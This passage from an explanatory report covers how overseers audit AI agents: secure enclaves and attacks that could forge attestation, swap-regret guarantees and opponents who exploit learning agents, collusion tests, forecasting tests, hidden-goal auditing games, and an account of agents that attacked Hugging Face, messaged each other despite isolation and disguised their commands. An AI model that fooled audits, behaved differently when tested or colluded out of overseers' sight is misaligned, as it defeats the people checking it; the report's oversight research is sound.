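| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom one must trust | The chip maker and anyone who can physically reach the machine | Nobody else with the secret, only the cryptography | The others not to pool their shares, including any helper |
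| Speed | Often 5–25% slower, and more when reading internals | Far slower than running the model | Far slower, with heavy network traffic |
| Model size | Hundreds of billions of parameters | Tens of billions in research systems | Best for small models |
| Questions one can ask | Almost any program both sides accept, including tests of internals | Precise questions, which the developer sees | Precise questions, which can stay secret |

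An enclave is the only practical choice for examining the internals of a very large model against a secret test.

### When the audited company owns the machine

Trask and colleagues (2026) argue that an enclave's guarantees fail only if the cloud company and the chip maker collude against the user. That is reassuring when the cloud company has no stake in the audit, but in the Gemini trial Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the chip makers were the only independent party.

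The evaluators also had to trust Google in other ways. Its engineers couldn't rewrite all of the model's software using public components, so AVERI couldn't inspect everything that ran in the enclave. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knew some of the code was closed to it and accepted the arrangement, which is reasonable for a pilot. But a company whose next release depends on the result would have much more to gain by cheating.

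A cheat may be able to break into an enclave without the chip maker's help. Researchers have broken enclaves by studying patterns in their encrypted memory and by sending them malicious interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause one task for another. In 2025, the BadRAM attack used memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. An attacker can then reach protected data through an address that the processor doesn't guard.

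An attack that reads the enclave's memory would expose the auditor's questions. An attack that extracts the chip's signing key would be worse, because the owner could then sign a report for an audit that never took place.

Chip makers can fix some weaknesses with firmware updates. On AMD's and Intel's chips, the key that signs the report depends on the firmware version, so a machine with old firmware can't sign a report as if it had been updated, and an auditor can refuse any version known to be vulnerable. Updates can't change the chip's design, though, or fix an attack that nobody has published.

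The owner of a machine can find such an attack much more easily than a burglar can, because the owner can open the case, connect equipment and practise for months on identical chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well current enclaves would withstand a determined adversary, and suggests that secure evaluations might need new chips. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, says enclaves are very difficult to use securely even when the hardware works, partly because the software that ties attestation to the release of secrets is still immature.

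If the auditor hosts the machine instead, the developer's weights are exposed to the same attacks. A data centre that belongs to neither side is safer for both, as long as neither can bribe or pressure its staff.

Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the audit on chips from two makers helps prevent forgery but doesn't help keep the test secret. Suppose the owner has a 10% chance of being able to break each kind of chip, independently of the other. It would have to break both to forge the result, so the risk of forgery falls to 1%. But breaking either one would let it read the test, so that risk rises from 10% to 19%. An auditor can limit the harm from a stolen test by writing new questions for every audit, since the owner gains little from questions that nobody will use again.

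MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design for parties that trust each other very little, such as rival governments, and it doesn't need chips that both sides trust. Guards and inspectors would control the site and check that the equipment is wired correctly. Devices on the network cables would record what passes through, and separate hardware would rerun some of the work to check it. Only a few simple devices that do jobs such as hashing and comparing data would have to be completely secure. For an important audit, a company could use a smaller version in which the auditor chooses the machine, seals it and watches it until the test ends.

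## Auditing an agent that keeps learning

A proof or a signed enclave report certifies one fixed set of weights. If a retailer's pricing agent adjusts itself after every sale, its certificate is out of date after the first sale. An auditor who tested the agent every Monday would still know little about its prices on Friday, because a rival's price cut on Wednesday could change them.

The auditor can instead examine the learning rule, the procedure that turns the agent's experience into its next choice. The rule can stay the same while the prices change, so the developer can commit to it once. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a common rule called exponential weights. In a simple version, every action has a payoff of 0 or 1, and the agent doubles an action's weight each time its payoff would have been 1. If a price of $10 would have had a payoff of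 1 three times and a price of $12 once, their weights are 8 and 2, so the agent charges $10 with probability 80%.

The auditor can use the rule to predict a limit on how much the agent could have gained by choosing differently, and this limit holds whatever customers and rivals do. The rule isn't enough to predict what the agent will charge next March, since that depends on what customers and rivals do before then.

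### Regret and swap regret

Let *r*<sub>*t*</sub>(*a*) be what action *a* pays in round *t*, and let *a*<sub>*t*</sub> be the action the agent takes. Regret compares the agent's total with that of the best single action in hindsight:

Regret = max over *a* of Σ *r*<sub>*t*</sub>(*a*) − Σ *r*<sub>*t*</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Swap regret compares it with what the agent would have earned by replacing every use of each action with the best substitute for that action. The function *f* lists the substitutes:

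Swap regret = max over *f* of Σ *r*<sub>*t*</sub>(*f*(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>)) − Σ *r*<sub>*t*</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Suppose a purchasing agent picks one of three suppliers each week and earns 1 if it picks the cheapest.

| Weeks | A pays | B pays | C pays | Agent picks | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A | 0 |
| 6–10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C | 5 |

The agent earns 5. Always picking B or always picking C would also have earned 5, so its regret is 5 − 5 = 0. But if it had picked B every time it picked A, and left its C picks unchanged, it would have earned 10, so its swap regret is 10 − 5 = 5.

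No single supplier was best throughout, so ordinary regret does not reveal the mistake. Swap regret does, because the agent chose A in exactly the weeks when B was better. Swap regret is never lower than ordinary regret, since replacing every action with the same one is also a swap.

A no-regret learner's average regret per round approaches zero over time, whatever the payoffs are. A no-swap-regret learner meets the same standard for swap regret. Both have to randomise. As Hartline explains, an opponent who can predict every choice can give that choice a payoff of 0 and all the others a payoff of 1. The agent then earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds. A learning agent therefore has to keep its next draw secret, as the guard does.

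If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and there are *k* actions, exponential weights can keep average regret over *T* rounds below 2√(ln *k* / *T*). With ten actions, this bound falls below 0.05 after about 3,700 rounds.

Blum and Mansour turn an ordinary learner into a no-swap-regret one by running a separate copy of it for each action. The copy for A covers the rounds in which the agent plays A, and the agent sets its probabilities so that it consults this copy exactly as often as it plays A. If B would have done better in those rounds, the copy learns to recommend B. The guarantee takes longer to reach, because the limit on average swap regret is 2√(*k* ln *k* / *T*). With ten actions, it takes about 37,000 rounds instead of 3,700.

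### What an informed opponent can extract

An opponent who knows the agent's payoffs can exploit its learning. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that such an opponent can secure roughly its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, provided none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (never better than some mix of the others). The opponent plays the same mixed strategy every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best. The supplier in the earlier example did this by promising careful work 51% of the time instead of 50%. Any other reply adds a little to the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner can't choose one often.

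Against some learners, the opponent can do much better. Exponential weights and many other common rules are "mean-based": they nearly always play the action with the best total payoff so far. An opponent can mislead such a learner by changing its play, so that the learner relies on a history that no longer applies. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with the following game, in which the opponent chooses the row and its payoff is listed first. The payoff of 0.1 can be made as small as one likes if the game is long enough.

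| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner plays Middle and the opponent loses 2. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, it earns 0 when the learner plays Left and at most 0 on average when the learner plays Right.

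Now suppose the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total. The table shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned by then.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right, if it breaks the tie that way |
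| 999 | −449 | −1 | 0 | Right |

The opponent earns nothing in the first 550 rounds and 2 in each of the last 450, an average of 0.9 a round. In the original version this average approaches 1.

The learner finishes with a total of 0, and no single action would have scored more, so its regret is zero. But Middle would have scored 1 in each of the 450 rounds in which it played Right, so its swap regret is 450. A no-swap-regret learner would not have kept playing Right when Middle scored more. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent facing a no-swap-regret learner can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection if the learner has only two actions or the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same number. The guard with two sites meets both conditions.

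Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if an algorithm has a swap regret of *R* on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game with the same number of rounds in which an opponent can earn *R*/2 more than its Stackelberg value. If the purchasing agent always responded to those ten weeks of payoffs as it did above, someone could design a ten-round game in which an opponent earns 2.5 more than its Stackelberg value. An auditor who finds high swap regret has therefore found a weakness, though the game that exploits it may not resemble any real market.

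### Private information and longer games

These results assume that the learner's payoffs don't depend on private information that changes from round to round. A purchasing agent often has such information, for example whether its principal needs a part urgently. Games with this feature are called Bayesian games.

Mansour and colleagues show that in some games an opponent can earn an average of more than its Stackelberg value per round even if the agent has two no-swap-regret learners, one for urgent orders and one for ordinary ones. The learner for urgent orders doesn't use what the agent's plans for ordinary orders reveal about how the opponent has been playing.

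Their solution is to compare complete plans, such as "pay up to $90 if the order is urgent and $70 otherwise". If the agent couldn't have gained much by replacing some of its plans with others, it has low "polytope swap regret", and the opponent is limited to its Stackelberg value. An agent's mixed choices can be split into plans in several ways, and the definition uses the split that gives the lowest regret. Mansour and colleagues left open whether this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Meeting it takes a lot of computation, because the running time of their algorithm grows with the number of plans, and ten actions in five situations make 100,000 plans.

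Negotiations add another difficulty because they are extensive-form games. Players move several times and see some of each other's moves, so a plan has to cover every situation the agent might reach. Treating each complete plan as a single action would restore the guarantee in principle, but a negotiation with ten yes-or-no decisions has 1,024 plans. The agent also has to estimate what the plans it didn't use would have earned, even though it never finds out, for example, what a seller's fourth offer would have been if it accepts the first.

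### Testing a pricing agent's records

US courts usually require evidence of an agreement before they treat high prices as illegal collusion, but pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes checking sellers' own records for this behavior. If rivals keep prices above the competitive level, at least one of them could profit by charging less, and its records will show that missed profit as swap regret, which the paper calls calibrated regret.

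Hartline and colleagues see problems with the alternatives. Reading the source code could leak trade secrets, and the code of a neural network explains little about its behaviour. Laboratory tests can miss the inputs on which an algorithm colludes, just as emissions tests missed Volkswagen's cheating.

In each round, the seller records the probability its algorithm gave to each price, the price it posted and the quantity it sold. It doesn't have to know its rivals' prices. The auditor then follows four steps:

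1. Estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. If the algorithm gave $8 a probability of 10%, posted it and sold one unit, the auditor counts ten sales at $8. Rounds in which the algorithm posted another price count as zero sales at $8. These errors cancel out on average.
2. For each price, find the substitute that would have raised profit most. The sum of these gains, averaged over all rounds, is the estimated swap regret.
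3. Repeat the calculation for every production cost the seller might plausibly have, and keep the lowest result.
4. Add a margin for error, and pass the seller if the total is no more than twice the target regret.

The test works only if the seller drew its prices from the recorded probabilities. Hartline and colleagues note that cryptography can ensure this. The guard's committed key would be one way to do it.

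The original test also requires the seller to have some chance of choosing every possible price, if necessary by picking prices at random in a small share of rounds. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement. If the seller never uses a price, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it did use. If it used no lower price, the auditor assumes every customer would have bought. Sellers therefore can't hide collusion by never trying a low price.

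The number of rounds that is enough for a reliable result is:

*T* = 2 ln(2*k*² / *α*) × (*kP* / (*r*/2))² × (1/*q* + 1)²

Here *k* is the number of prices, *P* the highest price, *α* the acceptable chance of error, *r* the target regret and *q* the smallest probability the seller gives to any price it uses. Both papers state the formula with *r* instead of *r*/2, but the 2024 proof needs *r*/2, which makes *T* four times as large. With that many rounds, a seller whose regret is at most *r* will probably pass, and one whose regret is at least 2*r* at every plausible cost will probably fail.

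Suppose there are five prices, the target is 10% of the highest price, the seller uses every price at least 1% of the time, and the auditor wants 95% confidence. The formula gives about 1.4 billion rounds, or 45 years at one round a second. Fewer rounds might be enough in practice, but the margin for error in step 4 comes from the same mathematics, so a small shop would fail the test even if its prices were perfectly competitive. Hartline and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the test suits busy online markets best.

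A seller that sets bad prices without colluding will also fail the test. Hartline and colleagues (2025) think this is acceptable because good pricing algorithms are easy to get. They also point out that the test evaluates one run, not the algorithm behind it. A seller that tosses a coin to decide whether to collude will pass if the coin comes up "compete", so the regulator has to keep testing.

### Why low ordinary regret isn't enough

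A seller can collude and still have no ordinary regret. Hartline and colleagues (2024) give an example with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2, and buyers who value each seller's product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Without collusion, the sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55. When they collude, both charge 0.66, except that the first seller charges 0.30 to buyers it can recognise as valuing both products at 0.5 or less.

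The first seller earns about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price would have earned about 0.177, so its ordinary regret is slightly below zero. But charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66 would have earned about 0.191. Ordinary regret does not show this loss because the seller gains just enough from picking out low-value buyers to offset what it loses by not competing for the others.

A rule that requires only low ordinary regret can pass sellers who charge high prices, even when neither seller has private information. Hartline and colleagues (2025) construct a market in which one seller uses a mean-based learner and the other manipulates it. Both charge more than the competitive price for a fixed share of the rounds and earn more than they would in competition, yet each seller's average regret approaches zero.

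The two sellers can't both have vanishing swap regret while they keep prices above the competitive level, but one of them can. Hartline and colleagues (2025) cite another study in which a seller manipulates a no-swap-regret learner into charging high prices. The manipulator's swap regret stays high, so the regulator can catch the manipulation, but only by auditing both sellers.

The same test would wrongly flag some useful cooperation. The programs that cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma each have a regret of 2 a round, because defecting against a cooperator scores 5 instead of 3. Such regret is a sensible reason to investigate two retailers, but not two delivery robots that take turns at a narrow gate.

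### The auditor needs the costs

A high price looks less suspicious if the seller's costs are high. To see how much this matters, Hartline and colleagues (2025) simulated the same two sellers using Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each price's value. In 100 runs of a million rounds each, the sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65 and earned more than they would have in competition.

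When the auditor used the first seller's true cost of 0.1, the seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 a round. If the auditor believed the cost could be as high as 0.3, the lowest estimate fell to about 0.003. A cut-off of 0.006 would catch the seller in the first case and clear it in the second. The simulation compared the estimates with the cut-off and left out the formal margin for error, which at this length and rate of experimentation would be far larger than any regret the sellers could have.

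Hartline and colleagues (2025) recommend that the regulator investigate what costs are reasonable in the market, and suggest that pricing software vendors could be required to log the costs their customers enter. The regulator would then hold figures that are valuable to the seller's rivals. The seller could reduce the risk of rivals obtaining them by running the test in an enclave that receives the costs and sales records and releases only "pass" or "fail".

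### What may be public

A company can safely announce that its agent has low swap regret, as long as the agent's dealings fit the theory, which assumes a game with a fixed list of actions and known payoffs. From the announcement, an opponent learns that changing its strategy over time won't earn more than committing to the best fixed one.

But an adversary may be able to take nearly everything with the best fixed strategy. A seller who knows that a part is worth $100 to the buyer can ask for $99 every time, and a buying agent that learns well will learn to accept. Low swap regret doesn't prevent this, so the principal still needs to keep the part's value secret.

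Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, show that keeping a learner's payoffs secret can greatly limit what an opponent gains. They construct two games in which the opponent's payoffs are the same but the learner's differ. Whatever method the opponent uses to find out which game it is in, some no-regret learner can keep it well below its Stackelberg value in one of them. The result doesn't show that every no-regret learner protects its payoffs, and Zhang and colleagues also show how an opponent that knows enough about the learning rule can uncover them.

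For example, suppose a buyer's agent prefers large orders if the supplier does careful work at least 60% of the time. The supplier doesn't know this figure, but it knows that the agent always shifts towards whichever order would have paid more in the last round. If the supplier does careful work 50% of the time and the agent shifts towards small orders, the figure must be higher than 50%. By halving the range with each trial, as the insurer did to find the guard's cut-off, the supplier can locate the figure to within about 0.1 percentage points in ten trials. The guard's operator could refuse to answer the insurer, but the buyer's agent reveals the result of a trial every time it learns from one.

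Zhang and colleagues give a similar method for mirror ascent, a family of learning rules that includes a form of exponential weights. Adding random noise to the updates slows the opponent down but doesn't stop it. Doubling the noise roughly quadruples the number of observations the opponent needs. Both methods assume that the opponent sees the agent's probabilities. An opponent that sees only the agent's actions would have to estimate the probabilities, which takes longer.

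| Information | What an opponent could do with it | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has low swap regret | Little, if it doesn't know the payoffs | Anyone |
| The agent uses a mean-based rule | Create a misleading history | Overseers, who should ask for a safer rule |
| The exact rule and its settings | Work out the payoffs from how the agent adjusts | The auditor |
| The principal's costs and values | Choose the most profitable commitment | The principal, and a regulator who has to check them |
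| The current totals and the next random draw | Predict the next action | The operator |

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent that improves with experience does not necessarily have a regret guarantee. Such an agent usually learns by adding notes to its memory while its weights stay the same, and no theorem limits its regret after it reads them. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the learning rule changes too, so an auditor's conclusions about the old rule may no longer apply.

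The theory also requires a fixed list of actions, a payoff for each and many rounds. A negotiating agent can write any sentence, and nobody knows what a different sentence would have earned. Even if its choices were limited to ten actions, an agent that negotiated 20 contracts a month would need about 150 years to complete the 37,000 rounds in the earlier example. Experiments can show whether opponents can shape such an agent's behaviour, but they can't rule out a method nobody has tried.

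An auditor can still measure the regret of a language-model agent that sets prices, because the test on sales records doesn't depend on how the agent works. The agent would have to state a probability for each price on a fixed list and let a separate program draw one.

A developer could also let a learning rule with a proven guarantee make the final choice. Hartline and colleagues (2025) describe a proposal by Chassang and Ortner to attach a "pricing wrapper" to a seller's algorithm so that the two together have low regret. In a negotiation, the language model could suggest ten offers and a no-swap-regret learner could pick one. The guarantee would cover only the choice among those ten. The list might still lack a good offer, and the model might still reveal its principal's limit in the message sent with the offer.

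## Checking that the overseer can in fact predict the agent

An auditor with an agent's weights, its logs and on-site access at the developer's office can still be wrong about what the agent will do. In that case, the principal has accepted the risk of a leak without getting better oversight. To find out whether the access works, someone has to make the overseer forecast the agent's behavior and then check the forecasts against what it does.

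### A test with two forecasters

1. Define the conduct precisely, for example "the purchasing agent accepts a price above $90", so that nobody can argue later about whether it happened.
2. Give the overseer its privileged access. Give a second forecaster black-box access only, with the same amount of time and the same number of queries.
3. Have a third person choose situations that neither forecaster has seen, from the kind of work the agent will really do.
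4. Both forecasters state a probability for each situation and publish a hash of their answers.
5. Run the agent and score both sets of forecasts.

The test situations should include many in which nothing goes wrong. Anthropic did something similar when it asked an auditor to say which of five models were saboteurs and included two harmless ones. If all five had been saboteurs, an auditor who called every model a saboteur would have got a perfect score.

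The score also has to reward honesty. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. One such rule takes the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and squares it, so lower scores are better. Suppose an auditor believes there is a 70% chance that the agent will accept the price:

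- Forecast of 70%: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21
- Forecast of 100%: 0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0 − 1)² = 0.30

The auditor expects a worse score from exaggerating. If the errors were not squared, the honest forecast would score 0.42 and the exaggerated one 0.30. Lower scores are better, so the auditor would then benefit from claiming certainty.

The gap between the two forecasters' average scores measures how much the privileged access improved prediction. If the averages are equal, the overseer needs another reason to keep the access, such as confirming which version of the agent is running.

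Squared error is a poor way to score forecasts of rare misconduct. If an agent leaks its price limit, a forecaster who gave that a chance of 1 in 1,000 and one who gave it 1 in 100,000 both score almost exactly 1. A logarithmic rule, which is also proper, gives each forecaster a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability they gave to what happened. The first forecaster's penalty is then 6.9 and the second's is 11.5.

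### OpenAI's forecasts of its own models

OpenAI has run a test much like this one on its chat models, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies that contained a given kind of misconduct as their forecast of how often it would occur in real use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misconduct before looking at the outcomes, although they had revised their method after the model's release.

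They compared the simulation with an older set of tests made of prompts that had caused trouble before. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the older tests did so in seven.

The simulation found it harder to beat a much simpler forecast, that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it did better than that forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misconduct, but its average logarithmic score was no better. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

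Williams and colleagues also measured how much OpenAI's private data helped. When they replaced recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The error on WildChat rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when the software that graded replies for deception or other misaligned conduct could not see the models' written reasoning, but that difference could be due to chance. The team works for the company whose models it tested, but it registered its hypotheses publicly in advance and corrected two of its own mistakes, even though both corrections made its method look worse.

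These are forecasts of rates, so they would help a regulator decide whether to license an agent, but a supervisor couldn't use them to decide which payment to stop. They also can't rule out very rare events. With about 700,000 conversations to check, the team could reliably find a new kind of misconduct only if it occurred at least once in about 35,000 replies.

### Whether access to internals improves predictions

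Auditing games test a different skill, which is identifying a model's hidden goal. One group trains a model to have the goal, and auditors who don't know it investigate the model. Marks and others introduced such a game in 2025. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game using conversation, data analysis and tools that read the model's internals. A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions, often because it stuck to an early theory. When many agents worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

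One trick from the 2025 game is to have the model write the user's next message, where it may reveal what it has learned to hide in its own replies. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this and 12 other sets of tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation. Having the model write the user's message didn't help when the investigator applied the trick itself, but raised success to 53.2% when a second model generated many varied prompts for it. The best tool, also black-box, reached 58.0%.

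Tools that read or altered a model's internals did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received only the lighter of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator could still fail when a tool produced the right evidence, because it used the tool too little, couldn't separate signal from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a theory.

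An auditor who has identified an agent's hidden goal must still predict when the agent will act on it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested prediction directly. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. A predictor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to forecast the rest. Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some had no training in explanation, and some confidently gave a false rule.

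When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool that read its internals. When they were missing or false, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while most other tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues warn that many earlier comparisons didn't check whether simple questions would have revealed the same thing. The second forecaster in the test therefore needs as many queries as the first.

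Planted rules may be easier to read than habits that a model picks up in ordinary training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied habits of the second kind. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A predictor read a transcript and gave the probability that a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading the model's internals, all successful in earlier auditing games, did not improve predictions over the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

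Two papers from October 2026 are more encouraging. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) reports that software trained on the internal signals a model produced while generating its reply can predict the model's behaviour notably better in cases where rewording the input changes that behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three tools for examining a model's internals helped an auditor find a planted racial bias, but one of them made a planted age bias harder to find.

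These results suggest that a principal who wants better forecasts should give the overseer realistic situations and enough queries before giving it access to the weights. But the tests cover only current tools, and most of them didn't involve searching for something like a secret phrase, which queries are very unlikely to find but gradients might. Karvonen and colleagues also barred their predictors from running the changed prompt, which an auditor with a copy of the agent could do.

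### Why a good forecast stops being good

A developer can change an agent after the audit without touching its weights, for instance by rewriting its instructions. In OpenAI's data, the typical rate of misconduct varied more over one model's lifetime than between successive models. Williams and colleagues couldn't separate the causes of this variation, because OpenAI had updated the models' instructions in that period and users' requests also change.

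An overseer can watch for such changes by repeating a fixed set of test messages and comparing the spread of replies with earlier results. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes comparing each round with both the previous round and the original baseline. The baseline comparison is important when change is slow. If a purchasing agent accepts a seller's first offer 30% of the time at the audit and 3 percentage points more often each month, no monthly change looks alarming, but after ten months the agent accepts 60% of first offers.

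A test environment that differs from the real one can cause larger errors. Williams and colleagues traced most of their worst errors, including the calculator one, mainly to such differences. They estimated that with a perfect copy of the environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the test replies through a different software pipeline from the one that serves users, a problem they have since fixed.

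Tools are a harder problem because the environment of an agent that reads files, sends requests and changes databases is difficult to copy perfectly. Testing the agent on the real systems instead could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

To solve this, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. In a test on coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, a third model had to tell the real ending of a session from a simulated one. At first, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitator also had the original session, the code as it stood at that moment, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real instructions,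 tool definitions and code. Its test conversations then passed for real ones 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, but the rate at which the models cheated didn't change significantly.

A test copy with an empty memory may behave differently from an agent that has stored six months of messages from suppliers, so the overseer should also test copies with realistic memories. Some agents behave differently when they recognise a test, so a forecast based only on tests may not hold in real use.

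Interaction among agents is probably the hardest of these problems. OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face in separate environments and meant them to have no contact with each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and around 700 joined the attack. Some took on tasks that another agent had assigned. A forecaster who had tested one agent alone would have seen no messages or assignments.

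Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to ensure that evaluation results generalize far beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from a model to a system and then to many agents adds sources of variation at each step, and called the result "a mess". Mallen still thinks evaluations have produced fairly strong evidence for some conclusions, including that current AIs aren't cheating on tasks to pursue very long-term goals.

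### What the Hugging Face investigators could not check

The investigators from METR and Redwood had an easier job than a forecaster, because the attack had already happened. They still struggled, even after their time at OpenAI grew from the planned two days to six. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the limits on their work in unusual detail. OpenAI set the dates and questions in scope. On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample was a poor basis for estimating how common any behaviour was. A broader search brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

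The AI analysts that did much of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that such output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The team didn't find any analyst lying but couldn't rule it out.

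The records also had faults. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their own commands, though every case the team found was a small experiment. To estimate how much was missing, the team tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that sent them. They concluded that their collection included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that gaps in the transcripts left them with only a little over 90% of the activity.

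Even people who study these risks professionally apparently didn't expect the attack. One investigator's account in Planned Obsolescence is titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. An overseer who relies on AI analysts should score them too, for example by mixing in transcripts whose correct interpretation is already known.

### An adversary that waits for the certificate

An adversary can defeat even an accurate forecast by changing its own behaviour after the audit. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) considers an outside party that can interfere with what an agent reads or is told. This party does nothing during the assessment, so the evaluator sees a normal agent. It starts interfering once the evaluator has issued a certificate that the evaluator won't withdraw.

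Suppose the certificate covers *H* tasks, the agent commits violations at rate *p* normally and *v* under interference, and an untouched agent has at least a 1 − γ chance of being certified. Singh proves that the adversary can cause at least this many extra violations on average:

*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − γ)

If a purchasing agent exceeds its limit on 2% of orders normally and 32% under interference, and has a 95% chance of passing the test, an adversary who interferes with the 200 orders it handles afterward causes an expected 200 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 57 extra violations. A stricter or longer test doesn't help as long as normal agents still pass it equally often, because the adversary doesn't interfere until the test is over. In Singh's experiments with simulated banking agents, interference that began after certification caused about two extra violations in every four tasks.

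Keeping the certificate secret may not help much either. Singh assigned a language model to interfere and gave it only unreliable clues about whether the assessment had ended. The model's average estimate of the chance that the agent was already certified was 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards, and it timed its interference based on those estimates.

Continued monitoring does help if the overseer can withdraw the certificate. Singh's monitor updates a running measure of evidence after every task and permanently stops the agent when violations are too frequent compared with a rate fixed in advance. The number of violations above that rate can grow only roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks allow about twice the excess. Against an adversary that could see the monitor's rule and current reading, the monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to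 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks.

The agents also completed fewer tasks, because an agent that loses its certificate stops working. An adversary that only wants to disable a rival's purchasing agent could therefore trigger the monitor on purpose. The principal needs a replacement ready, such as a person who can take over the orders while the overseer investigates.

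## Testing what outsiders can learn by watching

An overseer who predicts an agent well has no advantage over an adversary who predicts it equally well. Outsiders can learn a great deal by watching what the agent does, even if its weights and instructions are secret. The principal therefore needs a second test, in which someone with no privileged access tries to predict the agent and profit from those predictions.

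### What an outsider needs

Suppose a seller wants to know how a retailer's purchasing agent bargains. The seller can collect records of past negotiations and use them to train a predictor of the agent's behavior. It can also probe the agent by making offers just to see the response. If the agent runs on a commercial language model, the seller can rent the same model, give it a guess at the agent's instructions and practice negotiating with this copy.

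| Method | What the outsider needs | What keeping the weights secret does |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a predictor to past behaviour | Records of what the agent saw and did | Nothing |
| Probe with chosen moves | Repeated dealings with the agent, perhaps under several names | Forces the outsider to probe the real agent, where each attempt takes time and may look suspicious |
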